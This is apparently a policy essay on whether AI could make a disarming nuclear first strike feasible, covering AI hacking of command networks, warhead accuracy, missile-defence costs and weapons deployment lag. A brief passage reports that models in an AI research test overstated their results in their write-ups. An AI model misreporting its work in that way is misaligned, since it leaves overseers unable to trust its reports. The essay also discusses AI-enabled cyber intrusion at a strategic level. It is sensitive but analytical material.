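These results show that expert hacking has become very cheap. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts against copies of a network would cost a government less than one guided missile. The results also show that a model can find its own way through a network that follows good security practice, so a military that relies on such practice alone has reason to worry.

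Nuclear command systems differ from Zero Energy in more important ways than password quality. The models in the test started with a connection to the network, but getting a connection may be the hardest part of attacking an isolated network. Much of the equipment in nuclear command systems is old or custom-built, so a model's training data will contain little about it. Some of it, such as a purely analogue radio, has no software for a model to rewrite.

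Isolated networks can still be breached, however. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's systems had no internet connection. Zero Energy is also closer to a military network than to a typical company's network in one respect, because it uses no cloud services.

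The test is most relevant to the conventional networks around the nuclear system, which carry intelligence and situation reports and may run much the same software as companies do. AI that breaks into those networks could greatly undermine leaders' confidence in their information. It would be less useful for delaying an order, and far from able to silence every transmitter that can reach a submarine.

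Time is another difficulty, because even the fastest successful run took more than five hours and a missile arrives in half an hour. The attacker would have to break in well before the missile launch and then stay hidden. Nobody was there to respond to alarms in AISI's test, but a single alarm in a nuclear command system might cause a government to disperse its forces.

### One attempt and no rehearsal

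Nobody can test a cyberattack on a rival's actual nuclear command system without carrying it out. An attacker can build a replica, but intelligence about the real system will be incomplete and may be out of date. Stuxnet's developers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's, but by outside estimates it broke only about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines, over a period of months.

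Even perfect results on a replica would leave considerable doubt. If an attack works in 12 of 12 tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate is above about 78 per cent. They would need 299 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that it works at least 99 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the replica matches the real system. These doubts add to a leader's general reluctance to trust an untested first strike, because a cyberattack could fail without any visible sign until the retaliation begins.

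The access itself is dangerous if the victim discovers it. Software planted to read messages may look exactly like software planted to block them. Many warning satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, so a government preparing for a regional war might break into them without planning a nuclear strike. The victim would find an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis, and could reasonably conclude that it had to launch quickly or lose the ability to.

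War games suggest that officials would be tempted to use such access. Schwartz and Horowitz describe experiments in which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer put military officers, officials and academics in a tense simulated crisis. Many players who could exploit a flaw in the rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack. The result suggests that having such an exploit doesn't reliably make people cautious, though they may well be bolder in a game than in office.

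### Retaliation without orders from the capital

Some countries have decided in advance how to respond if they lose their command system. A new British prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort" by hand, one for each missile submarine. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The reported options are to retaliate, to hold fire, to use the commander's own judgment, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. A British crew can fire without a code from London. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

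An attacker who silenced every transmitter in Britain would not have blocked British retaliation. The submarine commander would first have to work out whether the government had been destroyed or only communications had been lost. By several accounts, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. If the commander concluded that the government was gone, the decision would then depend on a letter whose contents the attacker doesn't know.

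The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone turns it on, it uses radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on home territory. If it detects one and can't communicate with the national leadership, it transfers launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker. That officer can launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

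Perimeter is only partly automatic, because a person makes the final decision. It weakens the case for attacking the command network, since cutting off the leadership is one of the conditions that activate it. An attacker would also have to disable Perimeter, and could never be sure it had succeeded.

A government can also delegate launch authority without building anything. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A country that keeps strict central control gives up this protection. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles and isn't known to let its commanders launch without orders, so it may be more vulnerable to an attack on its command system than Russia or Britain.

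### How these safeguards could start a war

All of these arrangements make it more likely that a country can launch its weapons when it needs to, but they also raise the risk of an unauthorised launch. If a frightened government gives launch authority to 20 officers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it or misreading the situation during a crisis, the chance of an unauthorised launch in that crisis is about 2 per cent.

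Automatic systems carry a different danger, because hacking them could make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that in a crisis the sensors of a system like Perimeter have a one in 10,000 chance of reporting an explosion that didn't happen, and its link to the leadership has a one in 100 chance of failing by accident. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both occurring is one in a million. A hacker who cuts the link raises that chance to one in 10,000 and leaves the officer in the bunker as the only remaining safeguard.

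People have sometimes been a good safeguard against false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a computer error and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. An officer in his position today might trust a more impressive machine. A system's output can also reflect the fears of the people behind it. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it mostly data that fitted their suspicions. Its results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

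Governments might also be tempted to automate nuclear launch for reasons other than survival. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on the British public and members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

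In a study of 800 members of the public, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They were also more reluctant to defy it, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to doing so, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary threat. A second study of about 1,060 people left out the blunt statement that a computer, not Putin, would decide. People still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

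The 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions, rated the two threats about equally credible, at around 39 per cent, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, or thought automation would give them a better excuse for backing down. Unlike the public, who thought automation made an accident much more likely, the politicians saw little difference in that risk.

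The survey suggests that a state which automates its retaliation out of fear for its command network might also find the system useful for blackmail. However, the effect on politicians was modest, and a survey can't show what a cabinet would do in a real nuclear crisis. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the original Perimeter as a fundamentally defensive system, and notes that two American authors, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own. China, France, Britain and the United States have made commitments to limit AI's role in nuclear command, but Russia, the one country known to have built a system like Perimeter, is not among them.

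### Using AI to find the flaws first

A defender can use the same models to protect its command system. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, describes three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. A military would have to be careful with automated responses, because a program that disconnects a suspicious machine could delay a launch order.

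The defender has the real system, its software and wiring diagrams, and the engineers who maintain it. It can test the system as often as it likes, while the attacker has only a replica to test. But fixing the flaws it finds may be slow, because engineers have to prove that a repair to a nuclear command system hasn't broken anything else. They may not be able to change very old equipment at all.

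These advantages shrink if the attacker has a better model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer cyber requests, days after delaying the more capable GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, while GPT-6 Astra got through every time it finished. A defender one generation behind could have searched a similar network, found no way in and wrongly concluded that it was safe. Access to the software and the engineers might have compensated for the weaker model, but here a lead of months plausibly lengthens the window. A government in that position would do better to keep some channels that don't depend on software.

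## Destroying an arsenal and intercepting what survives

An attacker that has located a rival's weapons and delayed the order to fire them still has to destroy them. Those in silos are the hardest to destroy.

### How accuracy made silos vulnerable

A nuclear explosion destroys a silo only within a certain distance, the lethal radius. How often a warhead lands that close depends on its circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

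P = 1 − 0.5^((r ÷ CEP)²)

where r is the lethal radius. A half-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of about 300 metres against a silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. With a CEP of 800 metres, its chance of destroying the silo is 9 per cent. With a CEP of 300 metres the chance is 50 per cent, and with 150 metres it is 94 per cent.

Accuracy matters more than explosive power because r grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. r also shrinks with the cube root of the silo's hardness. Leitenberg (2026), whose analysis dates from the Cold War, notes that a moderately accurate missile might do well against a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch but have almost no capability against one built for 2,000. For a half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 600 metres,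 the formula gives a 46 per cent chance of destroying the weaker silo and a 16 per cent chance of destroying the stronger one.

In their Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, because missile guidance and submarine navigation had improved. By the formula, the lethal radius must have grown about fivefold relative to the CEP. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could now eliminate an arsenal of 200 hardened silos.

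Modern AI contributed almost nothing to this change. The brief appeared in May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Postol (2017) describes one large improvement that didn't require a more accurate missile. A new fuze makes a warhead explode above the silo when it would otherwise fly over and land too far away. A decade earlier, only about 20 per cent of the warheads on American submarines were suited to attacking hardened targets.

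In the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2018), the physicists Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted Lieber and Press's technical point but thought they overstated its importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos. China has since built 320 new silos, which weakens that objection. Lieber and Press replied that many states also keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters.

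### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

A large warhead that explodes at ground level throws up soil, which comes down as radioactive fallout over a wide area. Pimpale cites a 1986 study estimating that an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people through the explosions and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout.

Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that accurate delivery allows strikes with virtually no fallout. Pimpale estimates that a 5-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 50 metres could destroy a silo, as could a 0.3-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. Deaths would then fall to tens of thousands. The table applies the formula to those cases, using the same silo hardness of 2,000 pounds per square inch.

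| Yield | CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kilotons | 150 m | 94% |
| 5 kilotons | 50 m | 69% |
| 0.3 kilotons | 15 m | 86% |
| 0.3 kilotons | 10 m | 99% |

The last two rows are rough because the cube-root rule becomes unreliable so close to an explosion. Several countries have short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres, but no intercontinental missile matches that. Pimpale thinks AI could help intercontinental missiles reach that accuracy, because much of the work is in signal processing and the warhead's software.

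Small warheads would work only against targets that stay still. A 0.3-kiloton explosion covers about one-fiftieth the area of a 100-kiloton explosion, so an attacker would need about fifty times as many to cover the roads around a moving launcher. Bombers that have just taken off pose the same difficulty. An attacker who wanted few deaths would have to strike while launchers and bombers were at their bases, or know their positions almost perfectly.

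Conventional weapons would avoid fallout. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) calculates how close to a silo they must explode to destroy it, by comparing the ground motion from nuclear bursts with that from conventional earth-penetrating bombs. Lieber and Press doubt that conventional weapons can replace nuclear ones in a disarming strike. The most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has the force of about 300 tons. Because lethal radius grows with the cube root of explosive force, the nuclear weapon's is about four times as large, so it can miss by more when jamming or bad weather reduces its accuracy and still destroy the silo.

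### The chance that nothing survives

Even excellent weapons are unlikely to destroy every one of hundreds of silos. If an attacker destroys each of 300 silos with probability 0.97, nine survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 9,000 (0.97^300). If the attacker catches each of six submarines with probability 0.9, the chance of catching all six is 53 per cent (0.9^6).

Sending three warheads to each silo, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, raises the chance of destroying any one silo to 99.9 per cent and the chance of destroying all 300 to 74 per cent. But this takes 900 warheads, about half of what the United States has deployed. The calculation also assumes that the three warheads succeed or fail independently. Debris from the first explosion can destroy the warheads that follow, and if a missile fails, all the warheads it carries are lost.

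Shared errors change the odds more than any of this. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker's plan is sound, in which case it destroys each of the 300 targets with probability 0.995. In the other 5 per cent of cases, a shared mistake, such as biased guidance or a wrong estimate of how hard the silos are, lowers that probability to 0.495. Each target's overall chance of destruction is still 97 per cent, and nine missiles still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all 300 rises from 1 in 9,000 to about 21 per cent, and if the shared mistake occurs, about 150 missiles survive.

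The effect is more extreme for the submarines. If one detection method catches either all six or none, the chance of catching all six rises from 53 to 90 per cent, but the chance of missing all six also rises, from one in a million to one in ten. A leader would have no good way to estimate the risk of a shared mistake, because nobody has ever attacked a missile field with nuclear weapons.

Simulations in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* suggest that a real attack might fall well short of destroying an arsenal. Even on the most pessimistic assumptions, 100 to 200 American missiles survived in their silos, between a quarter and a half of the present force. This is consistent with Lieber and Press, whose 90 per cent figure applies to a single American warhead. A rival's missiles may be less accurate, and it may have too few to spare.

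### China's uncertain retaliation

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) models how well China could have retaliated after a Soviet strike in 1984 and after American strikes in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. China nevertheless considered its deterrent adequate, so Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

*Certainty of Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Wu, calls the idea behind this posture "first strike uncertainty". China only has to keep an attacker from being confident that nothing will survive; it doesn't have to guarantee retaliation. A small force can create that doubt. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives.

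The absence of an attack is only weak evidence that such uncertainty deters, since Moscow and Washington may never have wanted to attack China enough to test it. Wu's model also covers only the period before China built most of its present force. China now has about 620 warheads, and *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a US Defense Department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

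### How many survivors are too many

The attack on 300 targets leaves nine missiles, which the attacker could consider a success or a disaster depending on how much it is willing to lose. Standards for how much damage is enough to deter an attack have varied widely. Nine warheads could do far less damage than the US threatened in 1964, when the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, based deterrence on destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023).

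Many theorists of mutual assured destruction think nine surviving missiles are more than enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who, much like Denis Healey, expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly.

Advocates of damage limitation answer that a nuclear war might start anyway, and that losing two cities would be far better than losing twenty. In their 2016 article, Lieber and Press argue that a leader who is losing a conventional war may use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate, as NATO once planned to do. Strong counterforce might deter that leader, and would give the United States a better response if deterrence failed.

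Critics usually reply that this ability makes war more likely. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Physics & Society* that Russian officers are more likely to believe a false alarm if an American surprise attack seems thinkable. The United States has not settled whether it accepts mutual vulnerability with China, and Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe Chinese experts' distrust when Washington would not say.

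The table shows how much this choice changes the threshold for an attack on the 300 targets, assuming one missile per target and independent failures.

| Most survivors the attacker would accept | Chance of success at 97% per target | Chance per target needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 9,000 | 99.8% |
| 2 | about 0.6% | 99.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93.1% |

The same attack is therefore either nearly hopeless or nearly certain to succeed, depending on the standard for success. This matters for the argument about timing because a rival can't know which standard a future president will apply.

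Accepting some damage doesn't make submarines much easier to deal with, however, because a single missed boat could destroy dozens of the attacker's cities. In the six-boat example, the chance of missing at least one is 47 per cent. An attacker who wants to limit the damage from a missed boat has to intercept its missiles.

### Why interception is hard

A defender can shoot at a missile in three phases of its flight. For the first few minutes, the boost phase, the engine is burning brightly and all the warheads are still on board. This is the best time to hit the missile, but the missile is usually over enemy territory or a distant ocean. The warheads then coast through space for about 20 minutes, during which interceptors at one or two sites can protect a whole country. In the last half-minute or less, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and each battery of interceptors can protect only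 a small area.

Decoys are the main obstacle to intercepting warheads in space. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Drag separates the two once they re-enter the atmosphere, but that leaves almost no time to intercept the warhead. One proposed solution is to fire laser pulses at every object while it is still in space. Each pulse would vaporise a little of the object's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but barely move a warhead.

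The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 per cent, but 11 warheads would then use up the stock, and there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one got through. If a submarine survived the attack and launched its 80 warheads, even a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would have a 55 per cent chance of letting at least one through.

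Interceptors in orbit could strike during the boost phase, before the warheads and decoys separate. But satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from the missile to reach it in time. Suppose a missile's engine burns for three minutes, the defender needs one minute to detect the launch and fire, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second. The interceptor can reach a missile up to 480 kilometres away, so it covers an area of about 720,000 square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 700 times larger, so the defender needs roughly 700 interceptors to have one within range.

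If the rival builds a missile whose engine burns for only two minutes, the interceptor can fly for one minute instead of two. This halves its range and quadruples the number of interceptors needed, to about 2,800. The estimate ignores the interceptors' altitude, which makes the task harder, and the option of concentrating orbits over certain latitudes, which makes it easier.

*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society study that found stopping one older missile could take hundreds of interceptors, and stopping a newer solid-fuel missile at least 1,600. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also gives more than 1,600 for a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale uses 10,000 per missile as an illustration.

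A salvo is harder to stop than a single missile because each interceptor works only once. Pimpale assumes that a submarine can fire about one missile a minute, and that stopping ten from the same place would take ten times as many interceptors. The tenfold figure looks too high at that rate, because new satellites would keep arriving overhead during the salvo. But a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in under four minutes in 1991, and a crew that expected interceptors in orbit would have good reason to fire quickly.

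### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build Golden Dome, a missile shield with interceptors in space. In May 2025, Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be finished within three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

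In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated a far higher cost of $1.191 trillion over 20 years for a shield of the kind Trump had ordered. The shield's 7,800 space-based interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. They account for about $730 billion of the total, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). The CBO also said that a large attack by Russia or China could still get through.

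These figures depend on design choices that the government hasn't made public. Hussein (2026) notes that the CBO called its estimate "one illustrative approach", not the price of a specific proposal. Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he has also conceded that space-based interceptors may be too expensive to build.

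An estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is higher still, at $3.6 trillion over 20 years (cited by Wilkins). Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project on both technical and financial grounds in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Funding so far is much smaller. Congress has provided $25 billion for air and missile defence, according to *CBO Tells Merkley*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, and the Pentagon has requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Responsible Statecraft.

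### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. The United States faced this problem in the 1960s. It had begun designing a defence against a few dozen Soviet missiles, but by the middle of the decade the Soviet Union had hundreds.

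Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the ratio by automating most of the engineering and administrative work in aerospace. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense. This comparison, however, sets one interceptor against one missile. In orbit, the relevant cost is

price of one interceptor × number of interceptors needed per missile

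In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors could stop a salvo of ten missiles for about $20 billion. Half would go to building the interceptors, at $100,000 each, and half to launching them. The total comes to about $2 billion per missile stopped, far more than a rival would pay to add another missile.

A first strike improves the attacker's cost ratio. If it destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to build 20 more for one to survive. At an assumed $100 million each, those 20 missiles cost $2 billion, as much as the attacker would spend to intercept the one that survives. But the rival would do better to put its new missiles on submarines, where far fewer would be lost, or to give its existing missiles faster-burning engines.

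The estimate of $20 billion is also extremely optimistic. On the CBO's figures, each interceptor position would cost about $94 million over 20 years. If each interceptor lasts five years, that covers four successive interceptors at about $23 million each, more than a hundred times Pimpale's estimate of $200,000. Even if AI cut costs tenfold, as Pimpale expects, a layer that can engage ten missiles at once would cost $73 billion.

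Cheaper launches alone would not close that gap. At Pimpale's current launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram, putting 7,800 one-tonne interceptors into orbit would cost around $12 billion, a small part of the CBO's $730 billion. In *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, Albon (2025) reports that analysts reached the same conclusion.

Pimpale's case is stronger for ground-based interceptors than for space-based ones, which spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world. He expects the price of one rocket to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, with tens of small kill vehicles on each, and thinks a force of these rockets could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads apiece. At today's 55 per cent success rate, assigning eight kill vehicles to each warhead would give about a 58 per cent chance of stopping all 320. With 20 kill vehicles on each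 rocket, this would take 128 rockets, which would cost about $3 billion including a silo for each at the current price of $21 million.

If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defender couldn't tell apart from it, the defender would need ten times as many rockets, which would cost about $31 billion in total. A superpower could still afford that. The greater danger is that all eight kill vehicles could fail together, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. Better software might fix this, but nobody could be sure without testing it against the rival's real decoys.

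### Other ways to deliver a warhead

A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled into the target country in advance. Interceptors designed to hit missiles in space would not stop any of these.

Pimpale thinks most of the alternatives are manageable after a successful first strike. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, can threaten only coastal targets, and sonar near major ports might detect it in time for ordinary torpedoes to destroy it. Bombers would have few airfields left. Hypersonic gliders can manoeuvre around many defences, but they are heavy, so Russia's large Sarmat missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Interceptors in orbit could also attack the rocket carrying the gliders during its boost phase.

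Smuggled bombs are harder to dismiss because a first strike on military bases wouldn't destroy them. Hiding them would be seriously risky, since a country would have to trust agents abroad with nuclear weapons for years, and the discovery of one might start a war. But a government that expected to lose the rest of its arsenal might accept those risks, and it would need only a few bombs to threaten as many cities as the nine surviving missiles could.

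## How long it takes to turn a model into a fielded capability

Most of the hardware for a disarming strike doesn't exist yet. If an AI model designed a perfect interceptor tomorrow, people would still have to build thousands of copies, put them in orbit, test them and train crews. The time this takes, called the deployment lag, is the value of F in the formula for the window.

Sceptics base much of their argument on this lag. They point out that a model produces designs, code and analysis, but a state needs hardware to destroy submarines and launchers. AI can speed up some of the steps in making that hardware, and the steps it can't speed up then determine how long the work takes. A large American weapons programme takes about twelve years to deliver anything usable, so it would still take about three years if AI made it four times faster. Pimpale puts the present American lead over China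 at about seven months. By the time the new weapons were ready, China would have had an equally good model for more than two years, and it could have watched the construction from the start.

This argument is convincing for anything a factory has to make, but much less so for software that runs on data a state already has, where the lag may be a tenth as long.

### Which steps AI can shorten

A new capability usually goes through six stages. Researchers show by experiment that a method works, engineers turn it into a design, factories make the equipment, and crews launch or install it. Testers then try it in realistic conditions, and the military trains its people and writes doctrine, the standing rules for how and when to use the equipment. Each stage mixes desk work, which AI may be able to do, with physical work, which it mostly can't.

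The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the consequence in 1967, in an argument about how much faster a computer gets when engineers add processors. Applied to AI, Amdahl's law says that if AI can speed up a share p of the original time, and does that share s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

The table uses invented figures to apply this to a ten-year programme in which half of the time is desk work and AI does that work ten times faster.

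| Stage | Months today | Desk work within that | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and experiment | 24 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Design | 24 | 21 | 5.1 |
| Manufacture | 36 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Launch or installation | 12 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Testing | 12 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Training and doctrine | 12 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Total | 120 | 60 | 66 |

If AI made the desk work ten times faster, the whole programme would be only 1.8 times faster. Design would take up almost none of the time, and manufacture would grow to a third of the total. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the programme's speed, because sixty months of welding, launching and trials would remain.

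Company accounts give a rough idea of how large p might be. At the two American launch companies Pimpale looked at, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of both is desk work. If desk work took up 70 per cent of the time, the ten-year programme would shrink to 44 months. But spending is a poor measure of time. Pimpale gives the example of the star tracker, a device that determines which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and for qualification testing, where AI can write the reports but the tracker must still spend time in the test chamber.

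AI might also reduce the physical work, because a good simulation can replace some trials. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that one AI weather model runs about 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, and that weather simulation resembles the physics calculations behind many weapons. If AI halved the physical work in the example as well, the programme would take 36 months. Finishing within six months would require AI to do the desk work instantly and eliminate nine-tenths of the physical work.

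A government can also lose time before any of these stages begins, because it needs computers to run the model on. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the time from a decision to use a country's computers for a national purpose until that capacity is online. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, complained that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most important defence needs. They blamed missing computing infrastructure and slow procurement rules. A three-month delay would matter little in a twelve-year programme, but it would use up half of a six-month lead.

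### Proofs and flight tests

AI became very fast at mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Those hours add up to about a century of nonstop work by a single agent. A computer can check such a proof, so verifying it doesn't require building anything.

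Missile research can't be sped up just by running thousands of AI agents in parallel, as work on proofs can, because it depends on a small number of flight tests. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review of weapons programmes by the audit office of the US Congress, the Air Force planned seven flight tests for the prototype of a new hypersonic cruise missile but has since cut them to five. Officials say they have practically no slack left in the five-year schedule. The Army's hypersonic missile is more than two years late, partly because problems in early flight tests halted production until a test succeeded.

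Some military problems do resemble mathematics. Generous and colleagues describe a class of problems that need deep expertise but have answers that are easy to check, including code-breaking and new ways of identifying underwater vehicles. They estimate that half a dozen experts might cost a million dollars for each promising idea. An AI system could generate and test a thousand code-breaking algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, each AI attempt could be a million times less likely to succeed than an expert's idea and the AI would still cost less per success. Submarine detection fits this class only in part, because a navy has few recordings of its rival's quietest submarines to test a new method against.

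Protein research suggests we shouldn't be too confident that laboratory science must stay slow. Generous and colleagues calculate that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, until the 2070s. AlphaFold got there within a few years, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. AI extracted far more from those measurements than expected, and it could do the same with a state's decades of stored sonar recordings or satellite images.

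AI research falls between mathematics and missile testing, since its experiments run on computers but take time and money. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises work at the research group Epoch AI that tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

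AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from two case studies. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

These tests are relevant to nuclear weapons because Pimpale expects a small lead in AI to widen as better AI helps build still better AI. So far, AI seems to speed up the engineering in AI research much more than the invention. That is compatible with Amodei's report of faster progress, since engineering takes much of researchers' time. One training method and two papers are weak evidence of what the next generation of models will do.

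### What American weapons programmes show

GAO reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes in 2026. Among the major ones, the 43 that had delivered took an average of 132 months, or eleven years, from their official start to a first usable capability. The 17 that haven't delivered are expected to take 149 months on average. That figure is probably optimistic, because it leaves out six programmes that don't yet have new dates, mostly after long delays. A first usable capability means only that some units have the equipment and can operate and maintain it.

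Sentinel, the missile due to replace those now in American silos, began development in September 2020. Its costs rose so much that in January 2024 the Air Force had to report a critical breach of its budget limits to Congress, and the programme has been undergoing restructuring since. The first launch from a silo is now planned for the spring of 2030, and officials hope to field the missile in the early 2030s. Programmers have written only about 18 per cent of the software, a share that has barely changed since late 2024 because the team turned to working out what the software has to do. An AI model might have sped up that work by helping engineers settle the requirements, but writing code ten times faster would not have helped much.

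Space as well as labour limits how fast Columbia-class submarines can be built. GAO reports that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. The Navy expects delivery in March 2029 and a first usable capability in October 2030. To catch up, the shipbuilders moved every major section to a single yard by November 2025, though much of the work inside those sections was unfinished. GAO warns that finishing a submarine out of sequence can cause serious delays, because equipment fills the hull and leaves workers little room to move. An AI planner could improve the sequence, but workers would still have limited room inside the hull.

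Programmes that would help to find a rival's weapons aren't faster. The US Navy wants new surveillance ships to tow long arrays of microphones that listen for submarines. Delivery of the first ship has slipped by four years, to July 2031, and its basic design was about a fifth complete in January 2026. The shipyard also needs over 50 per cent more workers by 2028. Satellites are somewhat faster to field. The Space Development Agency, which buys constellations in batches for the Space Force, signed contracts in December 2025 for 72 satellites to track missiles and plans the first launches for spring 2029, about three and a half years later. A related set of satellites, meant to watch time-critical targets continuously, has no funding.

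The twelve-year figure reflects how the Pentagon buys weapons in peacetime, and physics accounts for only part of it. The Navy put off buying its next attack submarine from 2035 to 2040 because of its budget. The Pentagon has a five-year track for urgent programmes, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which delayed them. A government that thought nuclear supremacy was within reach could find the money and waive many of the rules. GAO's figures also leave out classified programmes, which is where any secret breakthrough in sensing would be.

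### Programmes that went faster

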